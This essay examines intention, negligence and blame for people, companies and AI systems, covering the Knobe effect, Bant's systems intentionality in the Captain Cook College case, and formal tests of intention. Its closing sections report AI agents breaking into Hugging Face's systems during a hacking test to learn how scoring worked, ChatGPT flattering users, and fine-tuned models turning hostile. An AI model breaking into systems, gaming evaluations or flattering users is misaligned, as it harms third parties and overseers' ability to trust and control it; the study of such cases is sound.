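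Some psychologists think the effect depends on how people understand the question. Laurent, Clark and Schweitzer (2015), in *Why Side-Effect Outcomes Do Not Affect Intuitions About Intentional Actions*, argue that people usually think of actions as intentional, whereas the questions in these experiments are about outcomes. According to *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020), people take the question about intentional helping literally, but not the one about intentional harming. Someone who says that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment may mean only that he intentionally did something he knew would harm it. Davidson could accept that claim without accepting that the harm itself was intentional.

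### Forgetting, companies and robots

The chairman knows about the harm in every version of his story, so these experiments can't show how people judge someone like Alessandra, who neither welcomed the harm to her dog nor knowingly accepted it.

In *Mental Control and Attributions of Blame for Negligent Wrongdoing* (2023), Samuel Murray, Kristina Krasich and colleagues proposed that people judge negligence by mental control, meaning how far someone can guide their own thoughts and attention over time. Participants blamed a negligent person more if they thought that person had more of this control, partly because they could more easily imagine the person not being negligent. This result is closer to Raz's idea of a failed competence, and to Murray and Vargas's account of vigilance, than to the idea that a lapse must express indifference. It doesn't show that people ignore indifference when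 a story gives evidence of it.

Participants also seemed to rely on their sense of their own mental control. In one experiment, people who first recalled times they had forgotten something judged negligent people less harshly. They may have been correcting an unrealistic idea of how reliable memory is, or making excuses for a fault they shared. The experiment doesn't show whether the harsher or more lenient judgements were more accurate.

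Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compares how people judge a human being, a company and an AI-controlled robot that knowingly risk causing serious harm in the same situation. Participants gave all three broadly similar ratings of wrongness and blame, and were also willing to attribute knowledge and similar mental states to them. When participants could say that the robot "knew" about the risk only metaphorically, they mostly didn't. But they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, possibly because they were reluctant to let the people behind it escape responsibility.

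Stuart and Kneer's story is about recklessness, since the agent is aware of the risk. In the content-ranking case, neither the company nor its software was aware that users were becoming distressed. People who blame a robot for ignoring a danger it has detected might not blame one that could not detect the danger.

### Bias or a partly evaluative concept

If moral judgements do influence judgements of intention, people may be making a mistake. Shepard gives the example of a boy who knocks over a girl in a playground. It would be absurd for the adults to decide that he did it on purpose if she broke her arm but not if she only got a scratch. Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer think something similar happens with the chairman, because people want to blame him and calling the harm intentional makes the blame seem justified. Such a mistake would be a serious problem in court, where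 the difference between murder and manslaughter can depend on what a jury thinks the defendant intended.

Sripada's experiment with the chemical company counts against the claim that blame distorts these judgements. Participants thought the chairman somewhat blameworthy whether he helped the company or harmed it. If they had been looking for ways to justify blame, they should have been reluctant to credit him with intentionally closing a polluter. But they were more willing to say that he intentionally harmed the company than that he intentionally helped it. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) also challenges the claim. According to Sripada, its studies, like his own, found that beliefs about the agent's state of mind help explain the effect.

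Knobe thinks people are using the concept of intentional action competently when they take the badness of an outcome into account, because the concept is partly evaluative. Other concepts are too. For example, nobody can tell whether a remark was rude without considering how people ought to speak to one another. When Sripada and Konrath showed participants both chairman stories and asked why the answers differ, most of them mentioned the badness of the outcome or the chairman's blameworthiness. This suggests they saw nothing wrong with considering these things, though Sripada thinks they may not have known what was really influencing their answers.

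An experiment can't decide between these views just by showing that moral judgements have an influence, because both views predict this. We also need to know what the concept is for. If its purpose is only to help us explain and predict behaviour, the badness of an outcome seems relevant only as evidence about the agent's state of mind. If it also helps us decide what to hold against people, badness may be relevant in its own right.

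Knobe accepts that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", because people might generally call side effects intentional and be wrong. But Mele warns that an analysis that ignores the ordinary concept altogether may describe only a philosophical fiction. The experiments therefore matter most to philosophers who appeal to what people ordinarily think, as Clarke does against the regress argument. His case would be weaker if most people did not blame Bob. Zimmerman, who already rejects many everyday judgements of blame, could accept that almost everyone blames Bob and Alessandra without changing his mind about either.

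## Organisations whose systems cause harm

The chairman in Knobe's experiment heard about the harm before he approved the programme, so there was a person who could be blamed. In the ranking case, where a company's software distressed some of its users, there may be no employee who intended or foresaw the harm. If none did, an employee's intention or foresight can't be what makes the harm something the company did.

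Courts have traditionally looked for a guilty individual within the company. Under the identification principle, which English judges developed in the early twentieth century, a company has a guilty state of mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" has it. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, point out that this works for a small family firm but fails for a large company, where many employees and departments each hold part of the relevant knowledge. A company can also be vicariously liable for what its employees do. But a well-run company may then be liable for the conduct of one bad employee, while a badly run one escapes liability if nobody can find an individual at fault.

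Another approach adds together what different employees know. Suppose one engineer knows that the software promotes whatever attracts clicks, and a colleague in another department knows that upsetting posts attract the most clicks. Between them they know enough to predict the harm, but nobody has connected the two facts. The company would be rather like Clarke's Bob, who knew where he had parked and when the buses needed the space. Bant and Faugno reject simple addition because they think a company is more than the sum of its employees.

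### Decision structures and group agents

The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that companies have intentions of their own. Each has what he called a corporate internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart, which sets out who decides what and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. For example, a rule might require that the board vote and that its decision fit company policy. Suppose one director votes for a merger to please the chief executive and another votes for it to get a bonus. Neither motive is the company's reason for merging, which might be its policy of expanding abroad.

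French relied on Davidson's idea that one event can have several descriptions. Three people raising their hands to vote can also be described as the company deciding to merge, and the event is intentional under both descriptions, for different reasons. On this view, if a company intentionally runs a ranking system that distresses its users, the company has distressed them, much as a person who turns on a light can also alert a burglar without meaning to. But French's account, like Davidson's, has difficulty with omissions, because when a company fails to check on its users there may be no event to redescribe.

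In 1984 French added a principle for harm that nobody intended. He applied it to the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed all 257 people on board. Airline staff had changed the coordinates of the route without telling the crew. French held that anyone who learns that they have caused such a harm must change the practices that led to it. If they don't, and have no good excuse, they become responsible for the original harm too. He thought that by carrying on as before they adopt their earlier conduct as their own, but he did not think this proves that they intended the harm all along.

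The company's response at the June meeting can be read, more modestly, as evidence of what the company was already like when the crash happened the previous November, just as Victor's reaction to finding his dog unconscious would be evidence of how little he cared. It would be odd if a meeting could make a crash seven months earlier the company's own doing.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent in general as something that has representations of how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act on its representations to satisfy those motivations. A group is an agent if its organisation gives it all three features and keeps them reasonably consistent over time. A company with a functioning board usually qualifies, but a crowd of shoppers doesn't.

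List and Pettit's main argument for taking group attitudes seriously comes from voting. Suppose a committee of three will launch a product only if it is safe, legal and affordable. Each member thinks the product fails just one condition, but a different one in each case, so all three oppose the launch. If they vote on the conditions one at a time, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the committee launches a product that every member thought it should not launch. If they vote directly on the launch, they reject it even though a majority thinks each condition is met. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that meets a few plausible requirements, majority voting included, can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes reach conclusions that its members don't share.

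If the product then injures somebody, each member can truthfully say that they were against it. List and Pettit think the group itself can be responsible if it faced a choice between better and worse options, had the understanding and evidence to judge them, and controlled which one it took. The ranking company faced such a choice and controlled its software. It is less clear that the company had the evidence, because it never collected any about how its users felt. Showing that a company is an agent also doesn't settle which harms are its own doing, just as Alessandra's being an agent doesn't settle whether her lapse was hers.

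### Reading a state of mind from a system

The legal scholar Elise Bant names French and List and Pettit among her main influences, but she wants a test that courts can apply. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, she calls her account "systems intentionality". It starts from the fact that a company has no natural mind or memory. Its staff change, forget things and make mistakes, so it can act consistently only by adopting systems, which are organised sets of steps for producing some conduct or result. She concludes that a company's systems both reveal and embody its state of mind, so nobody has to guess at a hidden mental state behind them.

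Systems vary in how general and formal they are. Policies express a company's broad aims and beliefs, and more specific systems put these into effect. Practices develop through repetition and often pass from one generation of employees to the next. A pattern of similar events is not by itself evidence of intention, although it may be evidence that a system is producing the events.

If a company publishes an environmental policy but its daily practice is to make a profit at any cost, Bant takes the practice to show what the company really values. She cites a public inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria that contrasted Crown casino's "responsible gaming" policy with its conduct.

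These systems resemble policies in Bratman's sense, and French later adopted Bratman's theory of intention. But a company's practice, unlike such a policy, can develop without anyone intending it to, so it may be more like a habit. Bant thinks a habit becomes one of the company's systems when the company adopts it, for example by training new staff to follow it.

She uses a cake recipe to explain how a court could identify particular states of mind:

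- **Intention to do something.** Anyone who follows a recipe means to bake. Similarly, a company that runs a system intends the conduct that the system organises.
- **Intention to bring about a result.** If a system is apt to produce a certain result, and always or usually does produce it, a court may find that the company intended the result as well.
- **Knowledge.** A cook who successfully follows the recipe must know about the flour, the eggs and the main steps. A company likewise knows whatever it needs to know for its system to work.
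- **Recklessness.** A company is reckless if it unreasonably goes on running a system despite a known risk. Its knowledge of the risk may be clear from the design of the system, or from repeated harm that it has done nothing about.

Australian banks and other companies have often explained misconduct as a "systems error" or an administrative mistake. Bant replies with the example of a cook who claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes. The first few times may be a mistake, but if it keeps happening, and especially if the cook starts selling the pancakes, the cook is using a pancake recipe, even if it is labelled as a cake recipe. Suppose a bank charges fees to customers who have died. If a software update caused this for a month, it was probably an error, but if the bank has collected the fees for ten years and has a standard letter for relatives who complain, the fees are part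 of how it does business.

Real errors can still happen. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, gives the examples of a food processor that breaks down and a relative who sabotages the mixture. Bant would make the company prove that something like this went wrong, because a system is unlikely to run smoothly by accident.

Bant also treats what a system leaves out as part of its design. This helps with omissions, but it makes a company unlike Alessandra, whose ability to remember her dog failed that afternoon. If a company has no procedure for checking on its users, nothing has failed, because checking was never part of what it does. If it has a weekly check and an employee misses one, the case is more like Alessandra's. Bant could call that a mistake, but her account of intention doesn't settle whether the lapse is still the company's own.

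### Captain Cook College

The High Court of Australia considered these ideas in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners, trading as Captain Cook College, sold online diploma courses. The government paid students' fees directly to the College, and each student then owed the government the fees plus a 20% charge. The debt arose on a fixed "census date", even if the student never studied.

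The College paid recruiters a commission for each student. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2025), the College knew that some recruiters regularly signed up people who didn't understand the debt or lacked the reading skills or equipment for the course. At first it had two safeguards. Staff phoned new students about 48 hours after receiving their forms to check that they understood what they were taking on. The College also withdrew students before the census date if it couldn't reach them or they weren't taking part in the course.

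The recruiters disliked these checks and began taking students to other colleges. In September 2015 the College stopped both checks. Recruiters could now telephone the College themselves to complete the check, and students who never responded stayed enrolled. Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, reports that about half of the students had previously withdrawn before the census date. The College's income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. The consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports in *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties* that about 5,500 people were left owing more than A$60 million, and around 86% of them never logged in to their course. The government eventually waived the debts.

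Australian law prohibits "unconscionable" conduct in trade, which roughly means conduct so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. All seven judges held that the College's conduct was unconscionable, although the College argued that it had not intended its recruiters to mislead anyone or its students to end up with useless debts. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces part of the joint reasons of Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, who thought the College's argument relied on an incomplete account of the facts. They endorsed the trial judge's reasoning, including his remark that the case would have been quite different if the College had tried to protect people but misjudged how.

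Justices Gordon and Edelman went further. Gordon cited Bant's model and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Edelman preferred the term "systems liability", but he too thought a court could establish a company's state of mind without first finding it in a responsible individual. Both found that the College had acted knowingly and intentionally. Bant thinks two other judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, arguably endorsed Gordon's reasoning.

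A week after the judgment, Bant overstated this by describing it as a finding by the High Court that corporations think and act through their systems. In her 2025 article, she accepts that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case. The High Court of Australia's own summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), doesn't mention the model.

The case also doesn't test the model where it would be most useful, because some individuals knew what was happening. The College's chief executive, Ian Cook, admitted his involvement. The court held that Blake Wills, an executive at the College's parent company, was knowingly concerned in the conduct too. Knowing the essential facts was enough, even if Wills didn't realise that they made the conduct unconscionable. On Rosen's view of moral ignorance, by contrast, someone who blamelessly failed to realise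 this would not be to blame.

It is unclear whether the harm to students was unintended. Bant says the College removed its safeguards "to increase profits by enrolling unwitting and unsuitable students", which would make their enrolment a means to its end. The Federal Court declared, more cautiously, that the College knowingly increased the risk to students for the purpose of raising enrolments and revenue. The same number of willing and capable students would have suited the College just as well, which suggests that it foresaw and accepted the harm but did not aim at it. In that respect it is more like Knobe's chairman than a swindler who depends on his victims' ignorance.

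In an earlier appeal, the judges decided that recruiters had treated four students unconscionably, but that the College itself had not acted unconscionably, because it withdrew the students and cancelled their debts once it heard about them. This is close to French's principle, since the College's response affected whether the earlier wrong counted as its own.

### Corporate culture and corporate acts

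Australia already had a law based partly on French's work. Under the Criminal Code Act 1995, a prosecutor can establish that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence. The company may also be liable if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" covers attitudes, policies, rules and practices across the company or in the part where the offence took place.

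The reference to toleration brings these provisions close to quality-of-will theories, because a company can show indifference to an offence that nobody at the top ordered. Bant and Faugno report that prosecutors have made little use of them, mainly because it is unclear how to get from a bad culture to the particular intention or knowledge that an offence requires. They say the idea has worked much better in licensing, where a regulator must decide whether a company is fit to run a casino. This makes sense because a licensing decision is about a company's character, whereas a criminal charge is about something it did. Systems intentionality is meant to connect the two.

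The Code has a separate rule for negligence. A court can find a company negligent by looking at the conduct of many employees together, even if no single employee was negligent. This rule would fit the case of the ranking company better than the provisions on culture, but it applies only to crimes for which negligence is enough.

Before asking about a company's state of mind, a court may have to decide whether the company acted at all. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that what an algorithm does counts as the company's act if the company controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. Under this test, the ranking company could not disown the order of the posts because no employee chose it.

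Diamantis has also argued that people extend their minds with maps, notes and recipes, and that companies do something similar. Bant builds on this but disagrees with his method of inferring a company's state of mind from the circumstances, as we do with people. She thinks analysing the system directly avoids pretending that a company is human.

### Reform in England and Australia

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, considered both Australian approaches in 2022. It left them out of the options it put forward, though it suggested that systems intentionality might later be useful in drafting particular offences.

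The British Parliament has mostly kept the requirement to find a guilty individual but made it easier to meet. Since the end of 2023, a company can be guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority, and in February 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to other crimes. Since September 2025, a large organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures in place. Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

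Bant and Faugno object that "failure to prevent" offences tend to treat the company as merely negligent, even though a lack of precautions may show what it values. These offences also require somebody to have committed the underlying fraud or bribery, so they wouldn't cover harm like that in the ranking case.

In Australia, the courts have done more than Parliament to advance Bant's model. In May 2025 the Federal Court ordered the College to pay A$20 million for unconscionable conduct and its parent company to pay A$10 million, but both had gone into administration that March. Bant has since proposed applying the model to groups of companies, so that a parent could be directly liable for a system it runs through its subsidiaries. She acknowledges that much will depend on how later judges interpret the High Court's decision.

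### Whether companies only seem to have intentions

Since the 1980s, Manuel Velasquez has argued against French that companies are not morally responsible for anything. He reasons that people can carry out their intentions by moving their own bodies, but a company has to rely on the bodies of people who have intentions of their own. In a 2003 paper, he argued that companies have intentions only in the "as if" sense in which a dry lawn is thirsty. The lawn behaves as if it wanted water, but it doesn't want anything. He also worries that blaming companies lets the people who did wrong escape blame.

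List and Pettit can point to the committee that launched a product against the judgement of all its members. If "the committee decided to launch" were only shorthand for what the members intended, it would be false. Velasquez could reply that each member intended to follow the voting procedure, and the launch was the result. On that account, the case would show that no member intended the launch, but not that the committee did.

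A better reply is that the company's apparent intentions explain things that its members' intentions don't. A company may keep pursuing the same aim for decades while its entire staff changes, and find new ways to pursue it when old ones fail. A lawn can't do this. Persistence is not enough, though, because a thermostat also keeps a room at the same temperature whoever is at home. The company also needs to respond to reasons and criticism. Captain Cook College responded to the recruiters' complaints by redesigning its enrolment process within a few months. It is hard to describe this without saying that the College was trying to win them back.

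Lawyers may not need to settle the matter. Edelman wrote that the law treats a corporation as though its system were a natural person, and Velasquez could accept this as a useful fiction. According to an introductory article in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, a corporation can still think and act only through human beings, although courts can now attribute intentions to it directly from its systems. But a fiction is not enough to answer the question of agency. Velasquez's worry about individuals has less force in practice, since the court penalised Cook and Wills along with their companies.

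### Whose system is it?

Rachel Leow, who has compared Bant's model with other rules of attribution, explains corporate conduct through the way a company allocates and delegates its powers. On her approach, an employee's act counts as the company's because the company's power to do it has passed to that employee. This raises a difficulty for Bant, because a system can reveal a company's intentions only if it is the company's own, and we seem to need a rule of attribution to establish that. If three warehouse workers invent a quick and dangerous way of loading lorries and teach it to newcomers, their method is a system but may not be the company's.

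Edelman, who cites Leow's book with approval, wrote of systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant thinks this is too narrow if no other systems count. Directors could protect the company by deliberately not finding out about its worst practices, and courts would again have to search for a guilty individual. She would also count practices that the company has tacitly adopted, for instance by training people in them or paying bonuses for them. She cites Leow's own observation that people can in practice acquire powers that the organisation chart doesn't give them.

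Bant's reply is convincing about bonuses and training, which are things the company does. But if the managers have never visited the warehouse, it is unclear whether the company has adopted the workers' method or failed to notice it. Bant admits that this part of her model is underdeveloped. The difficulty is the corporate version of Sher's problem of saying which dispositions are a person's own.

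### Reading purposes back from results

The management theorist Stafford Beer often said that the purpose of a system is what it does. If that were literally true, every harm a system regularly causes would be intentional. A hospital that treats the most urgent patients first will regularly leave people with sprained ankles waiting for hours. Its system is apt to produce these waits and usually does, so a court applying Bant's test could find that the hospital intends them.

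Bant leaves some room to resist this conclusion. She says only that a court may find that the company intended the result, and she wants courts to consider the whole system over time, including how the company responds to harm. But a result that occurs regularly may be a foreseen side effect rather than an aim. Bratman's marathon runner wears down her shoes in every race, though doing so isn't part of her plan.

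What an organisation does when it can avoid the harm can show its attitude to that harm. The hospital would presumably shorten the wait if it had more doctors. The College already had a way of protecting its students and abandoned it because it was losing enrolments. This is strong evidence that the College knew about the risk and cared too little about it, but weaker evidence that it wanted its students not to understand what they were signing.

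On this approach, the ranking company intended to run its software and to attract clicks. It didn't intend the distress, which affected only certain users and was not what the software usually produced, and the software could work without the company knowing about it. If the risk was obvious from the design, or if users complained and the company left the ranking as it was, it was reckless about the distress that followed. If the risk was not obvious and nobody had yet complained, the strongest criticism is that the company should have been checking how its users were affected. That criticism concerns the company's competence and doesn't require any bad intention.

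## AI systems that cause harm nobody intended

In the ranking case, the software rather than any employee picked out the posts that upset people, which raises the question of whether the distress was the software's own doing.

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test software for it. Their definitions don't require the software to have a mind, and they give exact results in simple cases.

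### A formal test of intention

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) make this more exact in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have just as high an expected utility once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Expected utility is a number that measures how well an action's likely results serve the agent's goals.

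In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire for the money, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent, a wider notion sometimes used in law that includes side effects that were almost certain.

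The test counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off too soon. It intends all of these things, because it could skip any of them that were going to happen anyway.

The test also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't know that hitting this pedestrian would kill his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill him in this way.

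People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. The test therefore allows us to guarantee several outcomes together, but it counts only the smallest set that makes the alternative just as good. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she receives but gives her no reason to donate.

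Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had a similar condition for intending to influence something, such as whether a patient lives. They added that the particular outcome the agent intends must be the best one possible. Ward and colleagues show that this requirement can give the wrong answer. In their example, a recommender system chooses videos to keep someone watching, and scores best when the viewer falls asleep with the app running. On the earlier definition, the system intends the viewer to "watch" while asleep, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations bring about. Under the newer test, the system intends the ordinary viewing and does not intend the viewer to "watch" while asleep.

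### The ranking system in numbers

Suppose the ranking system can show a user item A, which will get 10 clicks and cause 3 units of distress, or item B, which will get 8 clicks and cause no distress. The system ranks items only by clicks, so it shows A.

We can test whether the system intends each outcome by imagining that B would produce it too. If B also got 10 clicks, it would be just as good as A, so the system intends to get the clicks. If B instead caused the same 3 units of distress as A but still got only 8 clicks, A would still be better, so the system does not intend the distress. Guaranteeing both outcomes would make B as good as A, but the clicks are enough by themselves, so the distress is not part of the smallest set of outcomes that does this.

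Now suppose the engineers give distress a weight, *w*. The value of an item is its clicks minus *w* times its distress, so A is worth 10 − 3*w* and B is worth 8. The system ranks B above A only if 10 − 3*w* is less than 8, that is, if *w* is more than 2/3.

| Weight on distress | Value of A | Value of B | Item shown | Does the system intend distress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13 | 8 | A | Yes |
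| 0 | 10 | 8 | A | No |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | A | No |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | B | No, and it causes none |

With a weight of −1, the system treats distress as a benefit. Guaranteeing the extra clicks alone would raise B's value to 10, and guaranteeing the distress alone would raise it to 11. B becomes as good as A only with both, so the system intends both, which is the formal counterpart of malice.

The system shows A in the rows for both 0 and 0.5, so an observer couldn't tell the two weights apart. If A caused more distress, a system with a weight of 0.5 would switch to B once the distress exceeded 4 units, while a system with a weight of 0 would keep showing A however much distress it caused. An engineer could therefore measure the system's indifference by making A more and more upsetting and checking whether the system ever switches.

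All this assumes that distress is a by-product. But users may click more because they are upset, for instance to find out whether the news is as bad as it sounds. Then if B upset them just as much, it might also get 10 clicks, and the distress would pass the test as a means to the clicks. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a causal path from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. Only this second version of the story has a path from distress to clicks.

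If Ward and colleagues apply the test to the agent's own model of the world, as they do with Louis, they can avoid the seemingly odd conclusion that software intends to cause distress when nothing in it represents distress. The ranking system's model contains only posts, users and clicks, so on this reading the system doesn't intend the distress, even if distress makes people click.

### Indifference and quality of will

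A weight of zero is somewhat like the indifference that quality-of-will theorists describe. Such a system does not care about distress in Björnsson's sense, because distress never guides what it does. The zero weight also helps explain the harm, since with a weight of 1 the system would have shown B. The same weight affects thousands of choices, so we don't have to rely on a guess about one afternoon, as we did with Victor and his dog.

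However, a hammer also lacks any concern for the people it injures. We hold Victor's indifference against him because we can demand that he show regard for others. Strawson thought we suspend this demand for young children, and we never make it of hammers. Measuring how much weight a system gives to people's interests doesn't tell us whether the demand applies to it.

We also can't tell from a weight of zero why distress has no influence. Victor knows that his dog is in a hot van and that dogs can suffer, but the ranking system receives no information about distress. It is more like someone who can't see a guest's face than someone who sees the tears and carries on. Suppose the engineers gave it access to users' complaints but still rewarded it only for clicks. It would use the complaints only to predict clicks, and if upset users clicked more, it might learn to look for posts that people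 complain about. That system would be closer to callous than the original, though it would still have no feelings.

The threshold of 2/3 is just the point at which these two items change places, and it has no moral significance either. Björnsson's account depends on how much care we can properly demand, and we can't work that out from the arithmetic.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also offer a measure of blame that doesn't depend on intention. It takes the amount by which the action raised the probability of the bad outcome, compared with an alternative, and reduces it if the alternative would have been more burdensome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that showing A gives a user a 30% chance of a sleepless night and showing B gives none. If B is no more burdensome than A, the degree of blame is 0.3. If B's burden is 2 points greater, on a scale where we set the maximum at 10, it falls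 to 0.3 × (10 − 2)/10, or 0.24.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who kills a patient with a heart condition by prescribing a drug whose warnings he was too lazy to read. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had rather than his own. For the ranking company, these would be the probabilities it would have had if it had checked how its users were feeling. The formula can therefore cover negligence, but only after somebody has decided what the company ought to have known.

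### Testing real systems

Engineers know what the ranking system values because they wrote its objective, but a language model's values are much harder to identify. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, then trained further to shape how it responds to people. For such systems, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the system changes what it does.

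Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised chewing an aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended to get the user medical help, because its advice changed once help was certain.

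Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user mentioned that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its response once that outcome was guaranteed. But perhaps the model hadn't connected the instructions with explosives until the user named one, just as Louis hadn't connected the pedestrian with his uncle. Or perhaps naming the explosive made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

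The behavioural test gives the same result as the original one only if the system does whatever is best for its goals however its circumstances change. Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear how far this is true of language models. The behavioural test is also very broad. By its standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it turns the heating off when the room is warm for some other reason.

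Still, the test is easier to apply to software than to people, whose hypothetical intentions Suárez thought only God could know. Researchers can often run the same system again and change one detail. The explosives example shows that it can be hard to change only one thing, but better experiments could reduce this practical difficulty.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks by using software tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

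One way to check this, based on the formal test, is to suppose that the agents had received a full explanation of the scoring at the start. If they would then have left Hugging Face alone, they broke in to learn about the scoring. If they would have gone looking for the answers anyway, wanting to learn about the scoring doesn't fully explain the break-in. Either way, getting into the company's systems was a means, so the agents intended it in the formal sense. But any trouble they caused the company that didn't help them was a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. The harm to Hugging Face could therefore have been largely unintended, even though the agents intended the break-in.

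### Dispositions in machines

Someone who doubts that machines have intentions might still think they exercise agency through their dispositions. Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply Ryle's distinction between fragility and acquired abilities to two kinds of AI. The older kind follows rules that programmers wrote. A chess program of this kind that keeps losing to a strategy will go on losing to it, because playing doesn't change its rules. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think its dispositions are like the fragility of a glass.

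A reinforcement-learning system tries out actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts what it does. Because it has to develop its abilities through this trial and error, Kasirzadeh and McGeer count them among the abilities of agents. But they call them "blended" because the abilities differ from human ones. They don't fade with disuse, and engineers can copy them into another machine all at once. The systems don't get tired or distracted, but they can fail in situations that seem only slightly different from the ones they trained in, where a person would manage easily. It can also be hard to tell which features of the training data a system has learned to respond to.

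The ranking system counts as a learner, since it adjusts to what people click on. But clicks are the only feedback it gets, so it can't learn from complaints as a careless driver can. When a user tells the company that a post kept her awake, her complaint changes the ranking only if an engineer acts on it. So although the company may be open to criticism about distress, the software by itself is not.

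Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether more advanced systems could respond to reasons. A program that improves at a game may just be adjusting to rewards, without understanding why one strategy is better than another. They think it plausible that the difference between adjusting to rewards and responding to reasons is one of degree, and that a system sensitive enough to its circumstances would need to represent reasons as well as react to them.

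Other philosophers avoid a single dividing line between agents and non-agents. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), describes a system's agency as a profile of how far it pursues goals, works independently, affects the world directly, plans over long periods and acts for reasons. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a similar profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting without outside control. They attribute a little agency to a sponge larva, because it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

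The ranking system has most of these capacities to some extent. It represents posts and users, predicts clicks, chooses what to show and learns from the results, all without anyone approving each choice. It plans little, if at all. On this approach, it has more agency in some respects than the older kind of chess program, but much less than a person.

A profile still doesn't show that the system exercised its agency in causing a particular harm, just as knowing that a company is an agent doesn't show which harms are its own. But the ranking case is easier than Alessandra's in one way, because none of the system's abilities failed to operate. The system showed upsetting posts by doing what it had learned to do, so if it ever exercises agency, it did so then.

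### Tendencies nobody asked for

The ranking system gave no weight to distress from the start because of the objective its engineers chose. Training can also produce lasting tendencies that nobody chose.

Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to collect a coin. A system trained on the ordinary version, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, learned to go to that end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, even directly in front of the character, the system ignored it and kept going to the right-hand end. A system trained with the coin in many places went for the coin instead. The designers wanted a system that collected coins, but the first system's training also rewarded going to the right-hand end, and they couldn't have told from its training scores which tendency it had learned.

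Chai and Railton mention a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT, apparently to make it more agreeable and supportive. The chatbot began flattering its users and became less useful, and OpenAI withdrew the change.

The most striking evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with code and receives code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or human beings. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions, it expressed hostility to people or gave dangerous advice, which the original model never did.

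The researchers also trained models on two other sets of examples. One contained secure code. The other contained the same kind of insecure code, but the person asking explained that they needed it for a computer security class. Neither set had the same effect, so the effect depended on giving faulty code to someone who didn't know about the flaws and would be harmed by them.

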